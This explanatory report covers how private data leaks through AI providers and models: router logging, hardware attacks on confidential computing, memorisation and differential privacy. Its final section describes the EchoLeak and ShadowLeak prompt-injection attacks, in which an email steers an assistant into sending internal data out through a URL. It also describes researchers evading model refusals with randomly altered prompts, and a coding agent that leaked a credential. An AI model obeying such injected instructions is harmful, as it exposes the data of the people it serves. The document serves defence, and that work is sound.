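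The router may also keep a copy. The payments company Ramp runs one that records prompts and answers by default and keeps them for a year, according to the product's listing on Slack's *Router* page. Providers may not offer zero retention for some of the most capable models. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention policy for business customers who use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, while OpenAI was testing a way to detect misuse without keeping the data.

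### How the companies responded

OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints, the connections through which providers offer particular models. Some of these endpoints had failed Dragos's tests, and OpenRouter withdrew the status from others as a precaution. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it had notified customers who might be affected. It is adapting the canary method for continuous testing, and endpoints must pass a check before they regain the status.

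Press reports disagree about which providers OpenRouter removed. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that these companies had published disclosures but does not connect them with the removals. Anoni.net reports that OpenRouter had not named the providers by 1 December. It is safer to treat their identities as unconfirmed.

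Novita said a routing error had sent some MiniMax requests to MiniMax's own service instead of Novita's own machines between 28 May and 11 November. Phala said an attacker had taken control of one of its servers and could view requests during processing. It advised customers to treat as exposed any requests sent to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter between 21 October and 8 November. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, gave similar advice about secrets sent to three of them.

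The leak at Together AI began when one of the company's own AI coding agents published a credential on GitHub (Faisal, 2026, *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*). The credential gave access to a private store of customers' prompts that the company had collected for testing, mostly on four days in June and July. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that an outsider downloaded the prompts and then tested secrets found in them. The download included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

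Those five decoys and MiniMax's admission are the best outside support for Dragos's findings, because both companies confirmed something that embarrassed them. No independent team is publicly known to have repeated the experiment. Sophos (2026), another security company, has seen criminals claim on underground forums that attacks may capture AI prompts along with other data, but such claims are weak evidence.

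### How far the findings reach

Dragos sells security products and benefits when companies worry about their suppliers. Its numbers also don't measure how likely a customer's data is to leak. The 200 keys from the largest breach amount to 0.01% of the two million prompts, but that percentage depends mostly on how Dragos divided its prompts among providers. During the periods when the attackers were copying data, they took every prompt Dragos sent to that host. They could also have taken everything a bank sent to it at those times.

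The worst findings concern routers, resellers and smaller hosts. They do not show the same failures at first-tier providers, the large companies that sell their own models directly, or in government editions such as ChatGPT Gov. *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* also notes that the study does not show that all AI providers disclose conversations. Dragos did record large US providers returning to fetch web addresses after a request, though an automatic scanner can make such visits. Dragos recommends going directly to a first-tier provider as the option with the least exposure, short of running the model oneself.

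Customers who buy directly from an AI provider still depend on that provider's suppliers. In November 2025 an attacker stole names, email addresses and other account details of OpenAI's API customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used. Techzine's *OpenAI sees API data breach via Mixpanel hack* reports that no prompts or passwords leaked.

The choice of bait also matters for banks and tax offices. Thieves try AWS keys quickly, and each attempt alerts the owner, but they can read a stolen tax return without triggering an alert. A bank could invent a customer, put her record in some of its prompts, and monitor the email address and phone number it gave her. It would learn of a leak if anyone contacted her, but not if a thief only read the record.

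### Cheaper precautions

OpenRouter's default settings allow storage, but customers can change them to restrict requests to endpoints with zero data retention and exclude providers that may store data. Opting out of training is not enough. Moore warns in Cybernews that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop", so customers should also choose the companies behind the router and use canaries to check where requests go.

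Another precaution is software that removes passwords and keys before a prompt leaves the organisation, but its accuracy is limited. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that the security company Apiiro searched public files and found 1,122 containing at least one real secret. One common scanner flagged 564 of them and another flagged 643. Neither scanner flagged 215 of them, or 19%. These programs look for credentials, so even a perfect one would not remove a customer's loan history.

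### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to protect data by technical means, rather than relying on the provider's promise. It processes data in a secure enclave, the protected area of hardware that the NSA guidance recommends. Anand Kashyap runs Fortanix, which sells the technology. He argues in Federal News Network that government agencies need it to protect data from their own administrators.

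To protect data in memory, the processor encrypts it before writing it there and decrypts it only when it returns. The key stays inside the processor, so an administrator who copies the memory gets scrambled text, although the program in the protected area can work with the original. Large models mostly run on graphics processors, which need their own protected mode and an encrypted connection to the main processor.

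The customer must then check that the protected area exists and is running the right software, a step called remote attestation. As the software loads, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character. The customer sends a fresh random number, and the protected area creates a pair of encryption keys, one public and one private. The hardware puts the fingerprint, the random number and the public key in a report and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, compares the fingerprint with the one it expects, and checks that the random number matches the one it sent, which shows that nobody is replaying an old report.

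The customer releases the key to its data only after these checks. It encrypts this key with the public key from the report, so only the protected area can recover it. The protected area then decrypts the customer's prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer before sending it back. A router between them cannot read the text it forwards, as long as the customer encrypts the prompt for the protected area. An ordinary web connection to the router encrypts the prompt for the router instead, which can then read it.

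### Attacks on the hardware, and what it leaves exposed

Researchers have broken this protection several times. In an attack called TEE.fail, published in October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix attached a recording device between a server's processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The processors they studied always encrypted the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so the team could compare the encrypted data and recover secret keys, including keys for signing attestation reports. An operator with such a key could forge a report and persuade a customer to send data to an unprotected machine. Another team, led by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, used a device costing about $50 to defeat the protection on servers with an older type of memory.

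These attacks require physical access, and Intel and AMD, the main makers of server processors, do not claim to defend against them. Most outside hackers lack that access, but the company that owns the building has it, and customers adopt confidential computing partly to avoid trusting that company. Other attacks need only software. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, described a flaw in AMD processors that let someone in control of a server interfere with a program inside the protected area. AMD issued fixes, but customers also need to check that the provider has installed them.

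Even if the hardware works as intended, attestation only identifies the software and cannot establish that it is safe. If Together AI's program for saving test samples had run inside a protected area, the attestation report would have correctly identified it. The customer would still need to inspect the code, which many providers keep secret, or trust an auditor who had inspected it, and refuse to send data to any version that stored prompts.

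Phala itself sells confidential computing, but it is unclear from the accounts by Faisal and ENTER.CO whether the compromised server was using it. If it was, the incident would be evidence about how well the technology works in practice.

The model itself can also disclose data. It might give a branch clerk the fraud team's file, or follow a hidden command to email the file to a stranger. Running the model in a protected area does not prevent this. The answer leaves encrypted, but it still reaches the wrong person intact.

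### Running a model on one's own machines

An organisation can avoid the outside provider by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights. Free programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp run these models locally, although Ollama also has a cloud mode that sends the work to remote servers. Some official rules already favour local models. Taiwan's 2023 guidelines bar government staff from giving confidential information to generative AI, but allow closed models on the government's own premises, depending on the document's classification, once the environment is confirmed secure.

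The table compares how each measure would deal with the failures in this case and with a model that discloses data itself.

| Failure | Zero data retention | Confidential computing | Own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder reads prompts on the provider's server | No protection during processing | Protects unless the intruder defeats the hardware or the software inside | No provider to attack, but an intruder may enter the organisation's own server |
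| A reseller logs prompts | Depends on the reseller's honesty | Protects if the customer encrypts for the protected area | Avoids the reseller |
| The provider's software saves parts of prompts | Forbidden, but hard to check | Protects only if the customer can verify the software | The organisation controls the software |
| The model gives a file to the wrong user | No protection | No protection | No protection |

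The cost of self-hosting depends on the size of the model. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list is Nvidia's DGX Spark, which costs $6,950 and has 128 gigabytes of memory. A model with 100 billion weights, compressed to half a byte per weight, takes up 50 gigabytes, so it fits. At the same compression, a model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes and would need at least four of these machines or a much more expensive server. A department with thousands of users would need even more equipment, as well as staff to run it. For most teams, Dragos considers self-hosting worthwhile only for their most sensitive work. Confidential computing can be cheaper to start with, because large cloud companies rent out suitable machines by the hour.

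Self-hosting also restricts the choice of model, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their most capable models. An open-weight model may be good enough to summarise case files or sort letters. An organisation can test this on a sample of its own work. With confidential computing, a customer can use a closed model if the provider offers it in a protected area.

The security work passes to the organisation, which must install updates, restrict access, watch for intruders and check the software it downloads. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) describes an attack on LiteLLM, a free program that organisations can run themselves to direct requests to different models. In March 2026, criminals published two malicious versions of the program. Within about 40 minutes they had collected credentials from a large number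 of automated software-building systems, and researchers later linked the stolen files to 2,488 corporate domains. Another company that analysed the theft cautioned that its figures measured exposure and did not confirm breaches.

Disconnecting the machines from the internet would block much of this, but Kashyap points out that an administrator working directly on a machine could still read the data. An organisation can run confidential computing on its own servers to limit what its administrators see. It also has to consider whether the downloaded model has hidden behaviour, which neither encrypting memory nor disconnecting the network would reveal.

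## What a model trained on private records can be made to repeat

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines can also train it on its own records. It would usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of texts. A bank might fine-tune a model on old complaint letters so that it drafts replies in the bank's style. The model may then memorise parts of the letters. Since 2018, researchers have been measuring how much of such material an attacker can extract.

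### Planting a secret and looking for it

In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini, Liu and colleagues described a test that researchers still use. They added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the text. The model had about 600,000 weights, too few to store the whole text. Yet when they typed the beginning of the sentence and the first two to four digits of the number, the model supplied the remaining digits.

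A test like this detects only complete memorisation. To measure weaker traces, the researchers worked out how much the model would help someone guess the secret. The tester chooses a format, such as "the random number is" followed by nine digits, picks one number at random and plants the sentence in the training data as a canary. After training, the tester calculates the probability that the model gives to each possible number and ranks them all, with the most probable at 1. The exposure of the planted number is then

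exposure = log2(number of possible secrets) − log2(rank of the planted secret)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, and log2 of a billion is about 30. If the planted number ranks first, log2(1) is zero and the exposure is about 30 bits, the highest possible value. If the model had learned nothing, the number would typically land near the middle of the list, with an exposure of about 1 bit. Each further bit halves the number of candidates an attacker must try, so at 20 bits fewer than a thousand remain.

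In the experiment, the model ranked the planted number first, giving it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by a single digit. A casual user would still have missed it, because the model's most likely first digit was 0 and the planted number began with 2. Someone who can read the model's probabilities can search more effectively, and Carlini and colleagues recovered credit card numbers this way from a model trained on the emails of Enron, the collapsed energy company. They also found that memorisation begins early in training, well before the model starts to do worse on new text, so stopping training sooner doesn't prevent it.

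The researchers then tested Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Google had trained it on the messages of millions of users. The researchers planted random phrases between 1 and 10,000 times among about a billion word sequences. A phrase planted once left no measurable trace. Even a phrase planted 10,000 times had an exposure of only 10 bits, which means it ranked in the top thousandth of candidate phrases but far from first.

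Testers now apply the same formula to fine-tuned language models. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses it because it can reveal a slight preference for the planted code even when the model never produces the code in its answers.

### What researchers have extracted from large models

Between August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models whose sizes the companies do not publish. As they report in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), they gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. In the best run for each model, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

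Gemini and Grok complied at once. Safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1 blocked the request, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions until one got through, which took 258 attempts for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. These were the extreme cases. The team tried eleven books still in copyright, and most runs yielded 10% or less of the book.

Newer models have replaced all four models. A famous novel is also a poor proxy for a customer's file, because long extracts from the novel probably appear many times in the training data. The experiment is more useful as evidence about safeguards, since training a model to refuse a request leaves the text in its weights, and a persistent user may still be able to extract that text.

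The rates are much lower for ordinary text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. The range is wide partly because researchers have counted different things. For example, a model can complete "the capital of France is" without having memorised any particular page, but a careless test counts this as extraction.

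*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measures how large this error can be. The researchers tested OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights and public training data. They gave it the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries that appeared after its training ended. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the later ones. It could not have memorised the later passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was prediction without memorisation. When the researchers required the next 50 tokens to match, the figures fell to 0.74% and 0.04%.

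An investigator of a suspected leak would need to make a similar comparison. If a bank's model produces a customer's ten-digit account number, the match is unlikely to be chance, even though it is short. If the model produces an email address made up of her first name, surname and employer's domain, it may have put the address together from details in the question.

Cooper and colleagues also distinguished what a model has memorised from what an attacker could realistically obtain. If a model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of it appearing at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A passage with a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts to extract with a 95% chance of success. The researchers compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, assigned to *The Da Vinci Code* with those it assigned to a later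 book by the same author. They found evidence that the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the novel would appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. The model had memorised almost nothing from *Killer Instinct*, another novel in its training data.

This gives an organisation some reason to limit how many questions one user can ask. But the limit doesn't restrict someone who steals the weights, since they can run the model as often as they like and read the probabilities directly.

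### Repetition, fine-tuning and model size

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) ran an experiment much closer to what a bank might do. They fine-tuned four models with one to two billion weights on 75,000 ordinary examples, to which they added 800 email addresses and phone numbers. Some of these appeared once in the training data and others 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. They then gave each model the text that preceded an address or number in training and checked whether the model produced that address or number. This assumes an attacker who knows that text, which is realistic for a bank's standard letters, since every customer has received some.

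Values that appeared once in the training data were almost never recoverable. With five copies, 46.9% of values were recoverable from Google's Gemma 2, and with ten copies, 88.1% were. For Meta's Llama 3.2, the share was 16.4% at five copies, 64.4% at ten and 94.7% at twenty. For Gemma 3, a later Google model, it was close to zero at ten copies but 61.7% at fifty. Training went through the data three times, so a model processed a value with ten copies thirty times.

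Different values appeared at each level of repetition, which could have distorted the comparison, so the researchers trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 values with increasing repetition. The average extraction rate rose from zero with one copy of each value to 36% with five, 90% with ten and 98% with fifty. The zero rate with one copy also makes it unlikely that the model was guessing the values from the surrounding text.

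The CISA case left open whether a stranger could obtain from ChatGPT a contract that an official had uploaded, and these results help answer that. If OpenAI trained on the conversation, the contract would probably have appeared once or a few times in an enormous body of text, like the rarest phrases in the Smart Compose test. Extraction therefore seems unlikely, though neither experiment used a model as large as ChatGPT's. A long-standing bank customer's account number is more exposed, because it may recur in dozens of letters, statements and call notes.

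However, the number of times a detail appears in the training data is a poor guide to whether it will leak. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 on 26,306 private discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. The task was to write follow-up plans, which did not require patients' names. The number of times a name appeared in the records explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the researchers could extract it. Names and other personal details in page headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers made each training step at least ten times larger.

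The two findings are compatible. Noor and colleagues kept the surrounding text constant, varied the number of copies and trained the model to produce the missing value. In the hospital records, the surrounding text differed from name to name, and learning the names did little to help the model with its task. A bank can expect more copies of a given secret to raise the risk that it leaks, but it can't rely on protecting only the customers who appear most often.

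Fine-tuning adds to the danger because each record makes up a larger share of the training. Training on other texts partly undoes the change that one record makes to the weights, so a single letter has little effect among a billion sequences but can have a lasting effect among a few thousand letters that the model goes through many times. Szep and colleagues made between 10 and 25 passes over their data. However, the size of a collection doesn't by itself determine how much of it a model will memorise. Their smallest collection, 2,553 pathology reports, leaked significantly less than the others, which they attribute to its size and to the sparser personal details in it.

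*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that larger models memorise more. The hospital experiment complicates this too. After fine-tuning, the version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights correctly completed 40 names, while the version with one billion completed 3. But the larger version had correctly completed 51 before it saw any of the hospital's records. These must have been guesses based on the surrounding text or on common names. A larger model can be better at guessing private details as well as at storing them, and the difference may not matter to the patient.

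### Was this person's record in the training data?

An attacker who can't see the contents of a person's record may still learn something sensitive by establishing that the model was trained on it. Researchers call this membership inference. For example, if a bank fine-tunes a model on the files of customers it suspects of fraud, anyone who can establish that a customer's file was among them learns that the bank suspected her.

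The simplest attack for testing whether a record was in the training data works because training on a text raises the probability the model gives it. The attacker compares the probability the model gives the record with the probability it gives similar records that were certainly not in the training data. In a stronger version, the attacker trains many other models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. Researchers usually report the results as an AUC, the chance that the attack gives a randomly chosen training record a higher score than a randomly chosen outside record. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

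These attacks do badly against models trained on very large collections. *CheckMIABench* (2026) used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published their training data in its original order. It compared texts a model had already been trained on with texts from the same collection that it had not yet been trained on, and confirmed that the two groups were indistinguishable without the model. None of the attacks did significantly better than chance on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried the stronger method on models with up to a billion weights. It worked, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The largest commercial models are far bigger, and training enough comparison models at that scale would cost too much for most researchers,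 so it is not known how well the strongest attacks would work on them.

Fine-tuned models are more vulnerable, though the risk depends a good deal on how the bank trains them. In one series of tests by Noor and colleagues, the AUC exceeded 0.96 for several models. In another series, which used the same training settings for every model, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.74.

The same scores would not reliably show a bank which customers' details its model will disclose. The membership attack that had done so well had an AUC of only 0.54 when the researchers used it to predict which values they could extract. A simpler score, based on the probability of the text, reached 0.69. An auditor who wants to know whether the model will repeat a phone number therefore has to try to extract it.

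### Cleaning the data before training

The simplest remedy is to remove private details before training. The organisation can drop records it does not need, replace names and account numbers with invented ones, and delete duplicates. Extraction rises steeply with repetition, so cutting ten copies of a record to one could greatly reduce the risk that the record is extracted.

Software for removing duplicates usually looks for identical or nearly identical documents, so it would catch a letter saved three times but miss an account number that appears in thirty different letters. Software that searches for the number itself can find those repeats, because account numbers have a fixed format. Names are harder to find because no pattern covers them all, and a description such as "the only dentist in the village" can identify a customer even after every name is removed.

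### Unlearning and output filters

Erasing a customer's data is harder once a bank has trained a model on it. Unlearning methods aim to make the finished model behave as though it had never been trained on the record. Szep and colleagues tested one that trains the model to give lower scores to the tokens it should forget, and another, preference training, in which the model learns to favour a version of the text with the personal details masked. Both balanced privacy and accuracy more consistently than differential privacy did, and both were clearly better against an attacker who sampled many answers.

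But the researchers had applied unlearning to one group of names and measured leakage on a different group. The result is good evidence that the model became less likely to produce names in general, but much weaker evidence that a method can erase one chosen person, which is what the customer asked for. The result also depended on the number and quality of the examples used. Older methods, which directly train the model not to produce the unwanted text, can make training unstable and damage the model's other abilities.

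The bank also can't easily verify that a record has been removed from the model, because another wording may still produce it even when the bank's test questions no longer do. Someone who has the weights might also recover the record by training the model further.

The reliable way to remove a record from a model is to retrain the model without it. This is very expensive for a large model trained from scratch. But many organisations fine-tune with a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. Both fine-tuning experiments used LoRA or a variant of it. If a bank had put customer data only into the added weights, it could remove one customer's records by deleting those weights and any backups, then training a new set without those records. This would cost a small fraction of what the original model cost to build.

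An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It can block anything that looks like an account number or matches a list of protected names. A filter that looks for exact matches will miss a number written out in words or a name with one letter changed. A broader filter will block legitimate answers, such as a complaints assistant's reply that needs to mention a customer's name. Ahmed and colleagues extracted books from commercial models that had several kinds of safeguards. Filters make accidental disclosure less likely and slow an attacker down, but they give no protection once somebody has stolen the weights.

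### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what any observer can learn about a single record, whatever method the observer uses. Consider two training sets, D and D′, which are the same except that one record appears in only one of them. Training involves chance, so each set could produce many different models. A training method M satisfies differential privacy with parameters ε and δ if, for every such pair and every collection S of possible resulting models,

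Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

When ε is small, training on either set produces any given model with nearly the same probability, so the model reveals little about whether the record was in the training data. The δ allows for a small probability that the limit fails, and a sensible δ is far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

With ε = 2 and δ = 0, examining the model can multiply an attacker's odds that the bank trained on a certain customer's record by at most e^2, or about 7.39. If he starts at 50%, which is odds of 1 to 1, he can reach odds of at most 7.39 to 1, a probability of 7.39/8.39, or about 88%. If he starts at 1%, he can reach only about 7%. With ε = 5, the attacker who starts at 50% can reach 99.3%, so the guarantee barely limits him.

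The usual way to train under this guarantee is to calculate separately, at each training step, how each record would adjust the weights, shrink any adjustment that exceeds a fixed cap, add the adjustments together and then add random noise. The cap limits any one record's influence, and the noise hides the influence that remains. The cap is not enough by itself. When Noor and colleagues used it without noise, Llama disclosed almost nothing at ten copies but every value at fifty, and Gemma 3 disclosed more at fifty copies than it had after ordinary training.

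With noise, at ε = 5, the researchers extracted none of the planted values from any of the four models, even at fifty copies. The mathematical guarantee can't explain all of this, because it covers one training example at a time. For a value that appears in k examples, the limit weakens from ε to k times ε. At fifty copies the limit is 250, which is weak enough to let an attacker be practically certain of the value. The researchers observed protection at that level only against particular attacks, and a better attack might extract some of the values. A bank that wanted a guarantee for each customer would have to treat all of a customer's records as one unit, which requires more noise or more data.

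### What the guarantee costs

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-weight model trained entirely with differential privacy. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, give its privacy parameters as ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They tested about a million samples from its training data and found no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model had shown some. The guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate, and some documents could appear up to seven times, in which case the effective ε would be about 14.

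This lowered the model's quality. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2, compared with 39.8 for the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation, it scored 39.1, compared with 61.0. The gap was only about three points on a test of social reasoning. Google's researchers consider it comparable with ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. It makes sense that general knowledge suffered most, since the training method treats a fact that few documents mention much like a private detail.

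The protection also covers only the data used in the original training. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without differential privacy, they recovered 45.8% of the values that appeared fifty times. A bank that fine-tunes an ordinary model with differential privacy protects its own letters, but not any personal data the developer had already used in training.

The table gives the fine-tuning results for all four models. Accuracy is measured on a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would score about 33%.

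| Model | Copies at which at least half the values were extractable, ordinary training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 10 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 10 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 50 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma, 1 billion | Not reached at 50 | 54.1% | 32.4% |

These losses may be larger than necessary. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used the same step size and number of passes with and without noise, but training under differential privacy often needs larger batches, larger steps and more time, according to Szep and colleagues, who also found it unstable. For the same reason, part of the protection in the table may come from the models having learned less of everything. On an easier task, sorting news stories by topic, Gemma 2 lost only about seven percentage points. A bank might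 accept that loss for sorting complaints into categories, but probably not for writing careful summaries of loan agreements.

### Plans to train on classified data

The US Defense Department has considered letting companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes the plan, based on an MIT Technology Review report that cites a US defence official. Training would take place in accredited data centres. The government would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon intended to test the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

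No one has publicly confirmed that training on classified data has begun. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, September 2026) reported early deployments of "military-tuned" models, but that phrase could refer to fine-tuning on unclassified manuals rather than classified records.

A leak between departments is more likely than a leak to the public, because the systems would have no connection to the internet, as Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari* notes. Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, warns in myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο* that such a model could reveal an agent's name, for example, to military users without the necessary clearance.

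Two officers with the same clearance may still be entitled to different files, because their need to know differs. Once training has mixed both sets of files into the same weights, there is no reliable way to restrict each officer to his own. If training data counts as an input under the NSA rule on classifying outputs, everything the model produced, even a weather summary, would carry the marking of the most secret report in its training data. The Pentagon could train a separate model for each group of users but would lose much of the benefit of combining the data.

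### Leaving the records in a database

The alternative to training a model on the records is to keep them outside it and retrieve them when someone asks. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* describes suppliers to US defence and intelligence agencies that do this. Brian Raymond, who runs one of them, Unstructured, says the approach allows strict access controls, with analysts retrieving only what their job requires. He has a product to sell, but the technical point is sound because software can check permissions for a file but not for something stored in a model's weights.

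A database makes deletion easy to confirm and lets a bank correct a wrong address the same day, whereas a fine-tuned model may go on producing the old one. The bank can also log who retrieved which file. If a model discloses a memorised phone number, the calculation does not show which letter it came from.

A few retrieved files may not teach a model what fine-tuning can, such as a department's vocabulary, the form of its reports or the difference between a routine complaint and a serious one. Narrow permissions can also make the model's answers worse by leaving too little material in its context. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calls this a Catch-22, according to The News International, because too much data creates a security risk and too little makes the tool less effective.

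An organisation can often fine-tune a model on letters in which invented names, numbers and circumstances replace the real ones, then retrieve the actual customer's details when an employee needs them. The model learns the form of a good reply from the invented letters, and if they are realistic, the organisation loses little by keeping the real ones out of training. The permission check then determines which records enter the context, but it does not control what the model does with them, and a retrieved email may contain instructions from an attacker.

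## EchoLeak and the problem of assistants that obey what they read

In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, warned Microsoft that an outsider could steal an organisation's internal data by sending a single email to one of its employees. The employee did not have to click on anything. The email steered Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches an employee's mail, chats and files to answer her questions. Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May and Aim Labs published the findings on 11 June. The researchers believed it was the first "zero-click" flaw found in an AI system.

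### How a stranger's email reached internal files

Suppose the employee works in a bank's lending department. The attacker sends her an email that contains instructions for an AI assistant. The mail system stores it with her other mail, so Copilot can search it alongside the bank's internal documents. The next day she asks Copilot about the rules for postponing loan payments. If the attacker's email is close enough in meaning to her question, Copilot retrieves it along with internal files and puts them all in the model's context.

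The model then follows the instructions in the email. It picks out sensitive details from the context and writes them into a web address in its answer, for example at the end of a picture's address. The employee's software automatically fetches the picture to display it, which sends the address to a server whose records the attacker can read. The details are in the address, so the theft succeeds even if the picture doesn't exist.

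Microsoft had prepared for attacks of this kind. It used a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to detect injected instructions, and it removed certain links from Copilot's answers. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack chained several bypasses to get past both defenses.

Copilot's permission checks worked. It searched only what the employee was entitled to read, but the attacker gained the use of her access. The flaw is therefore hard to describe in the usual terms of access control. The bank had correctly recorded who could open each file, but those records did not stop a stranger's email from influencing what the model did with a file in the same context.

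*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives two severity scores for EchoLeak. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10 (critical) on the standard scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Both scores are for an attack that works over a network and requires no account on the system and no action from the victim.

TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said it knew of no exploitation against customers. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI* reports that the company also said attackers had not obtained sensitive user data. No public evidence contradicts this, but Microsoft's assurance depends on its own records, and a theft would have looked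 much like an employee asking a question and her computer loading a picture.

A related attack, ShadowLeak, could have been even harder for an employer to notice. It worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to a Gmail account. An email with hidden instructions made the agent look for sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. OpenAI's servers made the visit, so it might never have appeared in the records of the user's browser or the employer's network. Software like the sensors that detected the uploads at CISA would have had nothing to inspect. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Nobody has reported real victims.

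### Why a model follows an email

Programmers have met a similar problem in databases. A bank's website might insert the surname a visitor types into a command written in SQL, the language that many databases use. If the visitor types a piece of SQL instead, the database may run it and return every customer's record. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database treats whatever the visitor typed only as something to look up.

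Language models have no equivalent. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions, because it only predicts the next token. The bank's rules, the employee's question, the account file and the stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to ignore commands between them, but the markers are tokens too. Like the bank's written instruction in the earlier loan example, these measures make a disclosure less likely but don't rule it out.

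David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. He compares the model to what security engineers call a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its own authority. He argues that an organisation should assume an attacker who reaches the model can do anything the model's tools allow. If it cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model. His judgement is about how current models work and does not prove that nobody could design one that keeps instructions and data apart.

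### Three conditions for theft

EchoLeak needed private data in the context, text from someone untrustworthy in the same context, and a way to send data out. Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and had seen it in a dozen products before EchoLeak. An organisation can check for these three conditions without understanding the model, and removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

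A bank can remove some of these conditions more easily than others. It cannot easily keep out untrusted text, since customers and strangers write to it constantly. It can keep private data away from some assistants, such as one that sorts incoming complaints by topic and doesn't need the account files. It can also close off routes by which data could leave, for example by displaying Copilot's answers as plain text that loads nothing from outside. That would have blocked the route EchoLeak used, even if the model had followed the email's instructions.

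It is hard to find every route by which data can leave. An agent that can search the web can put a customer's balance in a search query. One that manages a calendar can put it in an invitation to an outsider, and one that makes payments can put it in the reference line of a one-penny payment. Even if every route is closed, the attacker's email can still cause the model to write a false summary of a customer's finances, and an employee may act on it.

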